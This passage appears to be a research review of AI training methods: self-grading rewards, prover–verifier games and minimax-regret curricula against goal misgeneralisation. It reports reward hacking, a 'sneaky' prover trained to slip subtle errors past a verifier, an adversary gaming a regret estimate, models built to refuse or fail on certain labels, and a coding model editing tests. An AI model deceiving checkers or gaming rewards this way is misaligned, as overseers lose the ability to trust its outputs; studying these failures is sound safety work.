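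Simonds and colleagues also had the model write its own integration problems, solve them and judge the solutions. It reached 43% on a university integration contest, which they report as an 8% improvement, although the test had only 20 problems. In another experiment, GPT-4o, which scored 42% on this test, judged a learner that started at 50%. The learner reached 67%, so a judge can be useful without being the better solver. They suggest updating the judge during training to get past the point where the self-taught model stopped improving. The collapse in *Soft-SVeRL* is a reason to try that only with safeguards.

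Some evidence favours updating the scorer, however. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the reward was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-word predictions are from treating all words as equally likely. The learner soon exploited this reward when a frozen copy of the model measured it, but training remained stable when the learner's current weights were used instead. Updating the scorer may only have delayed the problem, though. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that as training on the same reward continued, two other small models became ever more certain while their accuracy on a maths test fell to zero.

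### What separates success from collapse

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains why such rewards can work at first and fail later. Majority voting, for example, gives a reward of 1 for the model's most common answer and 0 for any other. If training fully maximised this reward minus the usual KL penalty with weight β, each round would multiply the odds of the most common answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1, an answer the model gives 40% of the time would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round.

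This calculation does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to say. When He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a similar reward for confidence, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them.

In tests of five rewards based on confidence or agreement, performance eventually fell under nearly every setting. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers the total. Rewarding average certainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

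How long a model took to collapse depended heavily on its starting point. Under majority voting, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout training for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from examples. For a similar model without that preparation, the share was close to zero by step 200. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a test of a model that takes little compute, because models that lasted longer also gained more from training with correct answers.

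Unexpectedly, training was more stable with less data. With 32 or 128 problems, it remained stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it always collapsed. On a small set, the model seems to become more confident about those problems without changing much elsewhere. Even when 32 problems were chosen because the most common answer was usually wrong, training did no general damage, and scores on other tests rose. Self-grading may therefore be fairly safe for adapting a model to a small set of problems, but riskier for training it at length.

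Self-grading looks more promising on tasks where checking is much easier than solving. On Countdown, He and colleagues had small Qwen models check their own solutions. The share of correct rewards fell at first, as if the learner were beginning to exploit the checks, then recovered while true performance kept improving. A model already trained to follow instructions went from just over 60% to more than 80% and did well with either of two checking prompts, while a version without that training succeeded with only one. The advantage depends on answers being easy to check, so it may not extend to counselling or fiction, where judging an answer well is difficult.

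Giving the judge a few correct answers can also prevent the collapse. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the right answer for 10% of the training problems, the late collapse disappeared. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. They think these problems keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting. The form of the reward may also help, because it heavily penalises very low probabilities. If seeing the right answer cuts the probability of "Yes" to one in 10,000, the reward is −9.2, while raising that probability from 80% to 99% with a judge that can't see the answer gains only 0.2. One checked problem could then outweigh about 40 unchecked ones. Rentschler and Roberts tested this only on grade-school maths, where the right answer is a single number, so a judge that can see it has little left to decide.

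## Prover–verifier games and the order of play

Self-grading works best when answers are easy to check, and a prover–verifier game trains a model to write answers that a weaker model can check. The prover, a powerful but untrusted model, argues for an answer, and the weaker verifier decides whether to believe the argument. The prover is the learner here and the verifier is its trainer, although both usually learn.

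Prover–verifier games come from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science dating from 1985. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Soundness is the harder requirement because it covers provers that the verifier has never encountered.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this into a method for training neural networks. They reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover whenever the verifier leans towards "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

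### Leaders and followers

The outcome of such a game can depend on who chooses a strategy first. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, then picks the best response, which the leader can predict. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower is playing its best response, and the leader could not do better by committing to a different strategy, given how the follower would react. A Nash equilibrium, like the one in the proof about Self-RedTeam, has no leader.

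Ordinary training from human feedback also fits this description. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the designer who picks the reward model and the KL penalty is the leader, the learner is the follower, and reward hacking is the follower's exploitation of a badly chosen commitment. A frozen reward model is therefore a leader's commitment, but usually one chosen without considering how the learner will respond. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tries to account for that response by replacing the fitted reward with one designed for a learner with a KL penalty. In tests on methods that steer a trained model as it generates text, GPT-4 rated the resulting answers as good as or better than the alternatives 66% of the time.

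### A yes-or-no example

Suppose half of a set of large numbers are prime and the other half can be split into smaller factors. The verifier can't tell which are which, but it can check a proposed factor by dividing. The prover can find a factor whenever there is one, and it is rewarded whenever the verifier answers that a number has factors. Its two possible policies are to show a factor whenever one exists or to send the same vague message every time.

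If the verifier gives "yes" a probability p, the prover loses −log₂ p points. It loses nothing at 100%, 1 point at 50%, and 6.6 points at 1%.

| Who commits first | Prover's policy | "Yes" when there are factors | "Yes" when the number is prime | Prover's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | Shows factors | 100% | 0% | Infinite |
| Prover | Stays vague | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Verifier | Shows factors | 99% | 1% | 3.3 |
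| Verifier | Stays vague | 1% | 1% | 6.6 |

If the prover commits first to showing factors, the verifier learns that a number without a factor must be prime. It then assigns zero probability to "yes" on primes, which is the worst possible result for the prover. If the prover commits to being vague, the verifier can do no better than a coin toss, so the prover chooses to be vague.

Now suppose the verifier commits first, to saying "yes" with 99% probability if it sees a factor that checks out and 1% otherwise. Vagueness now costs the prover 6.6 points on every number, so it does better to show factors, and the verifier is almost always right. (With 100% and 0%, the prover's loss would be infinite under both policies, so it would have no reason to prefer either.)

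Anil and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the equilibria are useless when the prover leads. They call the prover's vagueness "flooding the zone", after the propaganda tactic. The prover's incentive to be vague depends partly on the form of the loss. A verifier that responds last will say "yes" half the time on average whatever the prover does, and a logarithmic loss penalizes variation around that average. If the prover's reward were the probability of "yes", it would average 50% whether the prover hid the evidence or showed it, so the prover would have no reason to prefer either.

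The paper also considers simultaneous play and varies when the players see the question. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its rule, it can choose "always yes" or "always no" to suit the question, and never learns to check anything. If both players choose at the same time, a sound way of checking is an equilibrium, but so is the verifier ignoring the prover. Every equilibrium is complete and sound only when the verifier commits first, before seeing the question.

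### Committing to a rule after predicting the response

The best trainer in this game commits to a rule, as a frozen trainer does, but chooses the rule by predicting how the learner will try to exploit it. This trainer resembles the strategic trainer in the worked example and the reward models that developers harden against attacks and then freeze.

A verifier that refits itself to the prover's latest behaviour is the follower. A prover that could foresee the refitting would benefit from giving the verifier nothing to learn from, but most learners don't look ahead like this.

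Gauthier and colleagues also study a learner that leads and a reward model that follows, but they conclude that foresight makes the learner better aligned. The results probably differ because the two learners can change different things. Their learner can switch to better answers, which will still score well after the reward model is retrained, so foresight steers it away from overrated ones. The prover in the example can't make a prime number composite, so it can only reveal or hide the truth.

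### Cooperative and untrusted partners

Finding Stackelberg equilibria takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the prover and verifier with alternating updates. They then froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by directly optimising the numbers in the prover's messages. The verifier therefore adapted during training, and its rule was fixed only during the test.

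In one task, a 10 × 10 image contained a small plus sign, either red or blue. The verifier could examine only parts of the image, and the prover could tell it where to look. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. For comparison, the researchers trained another verifier with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer.

Both verifiers accepted every true claim in the test. The one trained with an untrusted prover rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. The one trained with a cooperative prover rejected none. (The published table calls these figures precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The text also calls them specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which does fit.)

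A cooperative prover never makes a false claim, so during training a verifier that simply believes it scores as well as one that checks. Training therefore gave the verifier no incentive to check, just as it gave the CoinRun agents no incentive to learn that the coin mattered. An untrusted prover does make false claims, so the verifier has to check them to score well. When the image had no blue plus, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

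These results show that training can find a sound rule, but not how reliably it does so. For the plus task, the researchers reported the best of four runs, at a point in training chosen for its results under attack. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

The theory also assumes that a perfect verifier is possible. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) proves that equilibria can stop corresponding to sound checking if the verifier can make occasional errors. For example, if one kind of true claim is very common, a verifier that minimises its average loss may accept claims too readily. The paper restores the correspondence by scoring the verifier on its worst case and letting it question the prover over several rounds.

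They tested this on Python programs, half of which contained a small inserted bug. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and GPT-4o the prover. When the verifier could question the prover, its accuracy was about 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone. But part of this gap arose because the training method had biased the lone verifier toward rejecting programs. Correcting that bias raised the lone verifier's accuracy considerably.

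### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, reported the first test with large language models. It used models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school maths problems. In the main experiment, the prover had originally been trained with about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier. One prover played two roles, depending on its instructions. It earned reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. An answer key determined which solutions were correct.

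Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The researchers freeze the verifier and train the prover against it in both roles.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the collection and start again with fresh copies of both models.

Wolf and colleagues also got their best results from pooled data and restarts. The verifier keeps its rule fixed within a round, as a leader does, but it learns from the responses to earlier verifiers instead of predicting the prover's response. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) explains that a trick that works in one round becomes a training example for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

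The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution. Sharing a network with the helpful prover might have limited it, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained three kinds of separate attacker. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, two of the three kinds kept succeeding until round 4.

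The errors also became harder to spot. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from round 3 multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly and got 75 for the father's age.

The method fails if the two roles write solutions in different styles, because the verifier can learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of checking the maths. This seems to have happened when the researchers used a reward that put correctness (or incorrectness, for the sneaky role) ahead of being convincing. A very small classifier could easily tell the two roles apart throughout training, and the sneaky prover's task did not get steadily harder. With the main experiment's reward, the classifier did little better than chance by the last round.

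The verifier's size mattered too. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the provers wrote repetitive filler. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check anything useful, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They acknowledge that better training settings might have helped.

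### Could people check the solutions?

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover solely to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose sharply, but it wrote longer solutions, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible.

They then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. But its accuracy improved only half as much as that of the prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax.

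The game kept solutions as readable as they were at the start while accuracy improved. Some of its advantage over correctness-only training may come from shorter solutions, which are easier to read in 45 seconds. Adding a length penalty to correctness-only training would test this. The researchers also note that they could have stopped that training earlier, when solutions were less accurate but more readable.

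People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, which suggests that what fools a small verifier tends to fool people too. This result is much weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten people, who judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected their judgements.

The same pilot included a prover with no assigned role, which was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. In each round, the researchers trained it until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but people did not get better at judging the solutions. An adaptive verifier may therefore not be enough to make solutions readable, though the pilot's flaws also limit this result.

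### Separating solving from explaining

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover's job between two models. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing case for a different one.

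They prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts the translator's version of every correct answer, and the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the explanation.

In the experiments, the solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

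| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be almost the same as the solver's. Whether its explanations are easier to check matters more, and there is little evidence that they are. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first, and the explanations became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They also note that the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which might explain much of its low score.

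The translator also has to explain the solver's answers when they are wrong, as they were on 43% of the test problems. In the theoretical game, the translator earns more for making even these answers convincing, so only a sound verifier would prevent it from misleading people. The experiments used a different reward, in which an above-average verifier score counted against the translator when the solver was wrong.

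An explanation written afterwards may also have little to do with how the solver reached its answer. It can help people check the answer, but it is poor evidence of what the solver has learned to favour.

### Games between two learners

Other recent work has two learners play in sequence while the models that score them stay fixed. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* by Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), the leader writes an answer, and the follower reads it and tries to write one that a preference model will rate higher. The leader therefore learns to write answers that are hard to improve on. The follower's answers beat those from ordinary training on human feedback and from a game with simultaneous play, and the leader did about as well as the learner from the simultaneous game.

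Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a similar game to look for scoring errors. The follower looks for an alternative answer that makes several preference models disagree as much as possible, while the leader tries to write answers that leave little room for disagreement. People can then label the disputed pairs. In small experiments with a simulated judge, the game raised the share of pairs that were both disputed and ranked wrongly. Like the attacker of Bukharin and colleagues, it misses mistakes that the models share.

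### Has the helpful prover learned to be correct?

The helpful prover could have learned to solve problems correctly, or to write whatever this verifier finds convincing. The main experiment's reward favoured being convincing more than its name suggests. The researchers subtracted the average verifier score for the same problem and role from each solution's score, then rewarded the helpful prover as follows:

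| Solution | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score is 0.5 above average | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Verifier's score is below average | −1 | −1 |

An incorrect solution that is fairly convincing loses half a point, while a correct but unconvincing one loses a full point. This breaks an assumption of Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, that every correct solution earns the helpful prover more than any incorrect one. They chose this reward because it worked better in practice. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. They suggest this may be because it shared a network with the sneaky prover. Rewarding solutions for being convincing might also have contributed.

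The answer key still mattered, because a prover rewarded only for being convincing exploited the early verifiers and became less accurate. But some later verifiers withstood 8,000 steps of this training, so a robust enough verifier may be able to keep a prover accurate for a while without a key.

The human evaluation is good evidence that the helpful prover did more than exploit one verifier's quirks. If it had learned tricks that only worked on a small language model, people would not have found its solutions easier to judge in later rounds. But they judged only whether solutions to one kind of maths problem were correct, so their judgements can't show whether the prover would choose a correct solution over a more convincing wrong one, or write checkable answers in other subjects.

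The same network plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so it is also misleading to credit the helpful prover with values of its own. The sneaky instructions announce a "dishonest mode" and ask for a subtle flaw as a study aid. Training rewarded the network for both helping and deceiving the verifier, and it learned to do either on request. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful models to mislead weaker ones could also make them better at manipulating people.

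## Training situations chosen to expose the wrong goal

Testing which goal a learner has acquired requires situations where the intended goal and its stand-in lead to different behavior, as when the coin was moved in CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used a program to find such situations during training and give the learner more of them. The reward stayed fixed while the choice of situations adapted, as with the attackers that write prompts for language models.

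In one simple example, the learner controls a mouse in a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly every training maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the learner can do well by going to the corner and ignoring the cheese. If someone later puts the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still navigates the maze competently but goes to the empty corner.

Evan Hubinger suggested a maze like this in 2019. Langosco and colleagues built a version of it, and their agents learned the wrong goal when training never separated it from the intended one. Their experiment with a moved coin remains a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain the idea. The program that searches for situations comes from 2020 work by Dennis and colleagues on unsupervised environment design, in which a teacher generates levels, such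 as individual mazes, for a student to learn to play. Researchers had promoted this as a way to make agents learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Dennis, used it to influence which goal the agent learns.

### Measuring the loss with regret

A learner's regret on a level is the gap between what it earns there and the most that any learner could earn:

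regret = best possible return − learner's return

The return is the total reward from one attempt, with later rewards counting slightly less, so a direct route earns more than a detour. If the best route earns 0.95 and the mouse averages 0.15, its regret is 0.80. If walls seal off the cheese, the best possible return is 0, so the regret is also 0 whatever the mouse does.

The trainer should look for high regret rather than low returns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried searching for low returns. In most of the mouse-and-corner runs, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this search collected. Among randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner, the figure was about 18%. The learners did badly even on ordinary mazes, probably because they rarely received any reward.

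Regret also fills a gap in the earlier definition of goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directed behaviour but not how low the intended reward had to be. Researchers can use regret to set that threshold, C. A level is distinguishing if at least one of the best ways to pursue the stand-in has a regret of more than C under the intended goal. One is enough because a stand-in can leave choices open. Once the mouse has touched the corner, it has nothing more to gain there, so it might stay put or wander over to the cheese.

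In a non-distinguishing level, every best way to pursue the stand-in goal also serves the intended goal perfectly, so the reward can never discourage the stand-in.

### How the wrong goal passes ordinary training

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels. It rarely finds the exact optimum, so suppose it accepts any learner whose average is within ε of the best possible. The first theorem shows that training can accept a learner that pursues the stand-in perfectly if the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, is no larger than ε.

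The proof assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1:

1. On a non-distinguishing level, the corner-seeking mouse takes a best route to the cheese, so it loses nothing.
2. On a distinguishing level, it loses at most 1.
3. Its average loss is therefore at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1, which is α.

If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and training allows a 2% shortfall, the corner-seeking mouse passes. Distinguishing levels may be much more common after training. If they make up a share β of the levels, the mouse's average loss can exceed βC. When β is 90% and C is 0.8, its average loss is more than 0.72, even though its training score was within 0.01 of the best possible.

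This proves only that the wrong goal can pass. A mouse that goes to the cheese would pass too, and the theorem doesn't predict which of the two will result from training.

### Why the worst case rules it out

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the current learner's regret is highest, and the learner trains to reduce its regret on them. For a mouse that has learned to go to the corner, these are the mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

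According to the second theorem, a learner whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also earns within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels. The proof again takes three steps:

1. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy takes a best route in every maze. Its regret is always 0, which makes 0 the lowest possible worst-case regret.
2. A learner within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on its worst level, and so on every level.
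3. Its average regret therefore can't exceed ε, whichever levels it meets after training.

Ordinary training applies the 2% tolerance to the average across levels, so a learner can lose heavily on a few levels and still pass. Minimax regret applies the same tolerance to each level separately, so a mouse that loses 0.8 whenever the cheese is elsewhere fails, however rare those mazes are.

If the adversary finds only levels within η of the worst, the bound becomes ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any learner that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mix must meet the minimax condition. Other methods could still find such a learner, but it would have to meet the same condition.

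The guarantee weakens if the learner can't see everything that matters. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the mouse has time to try only one side. A mouse that picks a side at random has a regret of about 0.5 in each, and no policy can get its worst case much lower. Minimax training then gives it no reason to reduce its regret below 0.5 on other levels, even where it ignores cheese it can see. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that would keep reducing regret on those levels. The problem would probably be common with language models, which seldom have full information about a user's circumstances.

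### Three grid worlds

Neither theorem proves that real training reaches the minimax solution, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three simple games to test whether it does. Each game takes place in a 13 × 13 maze with walls on about a quarter of the squares.

| World | Intended goal | Stand-in | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share fixed training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
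| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Opening a chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, collecting them is nearly always useful, so a learner can come to treat keys as valuable in themselves. Such a learner wastes time collecting keys it can't use when there are ten keys and three chests.

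The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They then tested each learner on 256 distinguishing levels. Fixed training is a frozen trainer because it drew new random levels from the same mix throughout.

The two adaptive methods stored up to 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the learner only on those levels. Prioritised level replay, or PLR, could add only levels drawn from the original mix. ACCEL could also edit stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could make many variants of a distinguishing level it had already found.

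Both methods require the best possible return on each level. The researchers tried computing it exactly, which for keys and chests meant comparing 21,600 orders of collection per level. They also tried estimating regret from samples, by subtracting the learner's current average return on a level from the highest return it had achieved there. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret requires the optimal policy, so developers have to rely on estimates in complex environments.

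Fixed training produced the wrong goal until the share of distinguishing levels reached the values in the table. In the corner world, every adaptive method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested. Going by the published settings, only about 16 distinguishing levels would turn up in a full run of either cheese world (roughly 6,100 batches of 256 levels) at the lowest share. ACCEL could succeed with so few because it made copies and variants of them.

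On levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, the learners went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so the failures were not simply poor play.

The researchers also tested one learner from each corner-world setting on 122 versions of the same maze, each with the cheese on a different square. With better training methods, the mouse generally reached the cheese on more squares, but some learners still failed on certain squares. "Go to the cheese" describes such a learner's behaviour well but not perfectly, and an average score would not show where it fails.

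### Extra training and easily learned features

The adaptive methods took about twice as long to run in the two cheese worlds, because they required playing extra levels to estimate regret. The extra computation doesn't explain their advantage. In the dish world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended fixed training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With a share of 0.1%, the learner gradually stopped preferring the dish. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce the shortfall a learner can still have. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of fixed training reduced this preference less than most of the adaptive methods did in 200 million.

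The shares in the table also depend on how easily the learner can pick up the stand-in. The learner receives each maze as a stack of grids, such as one for the walls and one for the mouse. To make the dish easier to learn from, the researchers had marked its position in six grids and the cheese's in only one. When the dish also had just one grid, fixed training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding more dish grids made fixed training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adaptive methods. The 10% and 1% figures therefore can't serve as general safety thresholds.

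Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which features agents pick up. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of the pairs held out from the fit, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two the agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did, although both identified the target equally well.

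The features that agents learned to favour in the first stage also kept some influence after the second, even when the new target did not share them. When the two targets did share a feature, the agents learned less about what was new in the second target. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues found that their learners did not recover from an earlier round under a worse reward model. An adversary introduced late in training may therefore have to undo an established goal. The minimax experiments don't test this, because their adversary was present from the start. The long run in the dish world is more encouraging, because a learner that had come to prefer the dish eventually changed under the same reward.

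### Why a stronger adversary did worse

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL did worse than fixed training when it used the sampled estimate of regret. The estimate relies on the learner's best attempt so far being close to the best possible. This works well enough in the cheese worlds, where reaching the cheese once by luck reveals roughly how much reward a level offers. In a level with ten keys and three chests, a learner that spends its time collecting keys is unlikely to open all the chests quickly by chance.

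The numbers below are made up to illustrate the problem.

| Level | Best possible return | Best attempt so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The level that would correct the learner has four times the true regret of the ordinary level but only a fifth of its estimated regret, so an adversary that ranks levels by estimated regret trains the learner on the ordinary one. A learner with a worse goal is less likely to make the good attempt that would expose the problem.

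Fixed training doesn't use the regret estimate, so it went on supplying distinguishing levels at their usual rate. The estimate could mislead PLR, but PLR could choose only among levels from the original mix. ACCEL could also edit the levels it wrongly ranked highest and fill its store with variants of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this flexibility is why ACCEL was misled more than PLR. The problem is the same as overoptimisation of a reward model, except that here the trainer optimises the faulty score. With exact regret, ACCEL's flexibility was an advantage in this world too.

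Other ways of estimating regret have their own weaknesses. Dennis and colleagues originally trained two learners on the same levels and estimated regret as the difference between their returns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an attempt in which the adversary apparently learned to tell the two apart. It applied stronger forces to the learner it was meant to challenge and made the task easier for the other. This raised the measured regret without finding levels that would teach either learner much. The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary identified them.

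Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem worsens in larger environments. Their replacement did better in their tests. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* instead selects levels that the learner solves only some of the time. This avoids estimating the best possible return, but it would overlook levels where the learner always pursues the wrong goal and so never succeeds.

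### What the guarantee takes for granted

The second theorem assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, including the rare ones. A simple rule ensures this in a maze, but a reward model is most likely to be wrong on unusual inputs, and an adversary could amplify its errors. If a reward model scored flattery above honesty on a few unusual prompts, an honest learner would have high regret on those prompts under this faulty score, so the adversary would select them and train the learner to flatter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain there.

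Even correct labels may not be enough. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if every training label is correct, a model could learn either to predict the truth or to predict what the human labeller would say. The adversary would need a case where the labeller is wrong, and a reward that doesn't rely on the labeller, to separate the two.

The method also needs a way to produce distinguishing levels. When the original mix contained none, the main version of ACCEL could not create any, and it failed. A version whose edits could move the cheese anywhere, or switch whether keys or chests were scarce, still filled its store with distinguishing levels. But someone had to design those edits. They had to allow the cheese to be placed outside the corner, even if they didn't know that the mouse would learn to go there.

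Sometimes developers can't produce the situations that would expose a wrong goal. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately prepared language models to generalise badly. In one experiment, they gave a small model the same multiple-choice questions under two labels, A and B. They first taught it a mixture of two behaviours: answering questions labelled A while refusing those labelled B, and the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A alone then raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B from 40% to zero. A trainer that also sampled questions labelled B could have detected the problem, because the model had previously answered many of them correctly.

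In another experiment, a model trained on tasks labeled 2025 improved on those but still underperformed on tasks labeled 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on the 2027 tasks. The trainer could have written "2027" on more of the prompts, but a more capable model might tell real future tasks from imitations, and no adversary can supply the real ones in advance. These models were built to fail, so the experiments don't show how often such failures arise naturally.

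### Regret in language model training

Researchers have begun to choose training problems for language models by regret. In an early example, *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024), one model creates prompts and another answers them. The creator picks prompts with high estimated regret and writes variations on them, much as ACCEL edits mazes.

Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, applied the idea to puzzles and mathematics with answers that software can check. Their programs generate problems with adjustable difficulty, and the learner attempts each problem several times. The regret is:

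1 − share of attempts that succeed, if at least one succeeds, and 0 if none does

With eight attempts, a problem that the learner solves once has a regret of 0.875, and a problem that it always or never solves has a regret of 0.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to calculate probabilities for dice, with four random seeds. Their method reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for the best of the standard methods. As in the grid worlds, the trainer's ability to create new situations mattered a great deal. Ranking a fixed pool of problems by regret gave 31.2%, no better than choosing from the pool at random. Altering problems chosen by regret to make new ones reached 62.5%, even without random exploration, the method's other source of new problems. Regret did help once the trainer could alter problems, since altering problems chosen without regard to regret reached only 47.1%.

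This formula has the same blind spot as the sampled estimate in the keys-and-chests world. Suppose a coding model always edits the tests instead of fixing the program on a certain kind of task, and the reward correctly gives it 0. The formula then gives a regret of 0, and the trainer moves on to other tasks. This makes sense with GRPO, which learns nothing from identical rewards. So exposing a wrong goal can correct it only if the learner sometimes does the right thing.

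*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem. One language model designs interactive tasks as computer programs and also learns to solve them. It writes a hint for each task, and the estimated regret is the learner's reward with the hint minus its reward without it. A task that the learner never solves alone can still have high regret if the hint lets it succeed. In principle, a hint such as "fix the program and leave the tests alone" could reveal a coding model that can do the right thing but doesn't. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE averaged 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the best fixed-task method.

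But the designer also writes the code that gives the reward, so a mistake in that code can teach the learner the wrong thing. The assumption that the reward is correct is therefore much harder to meet than in a maze.

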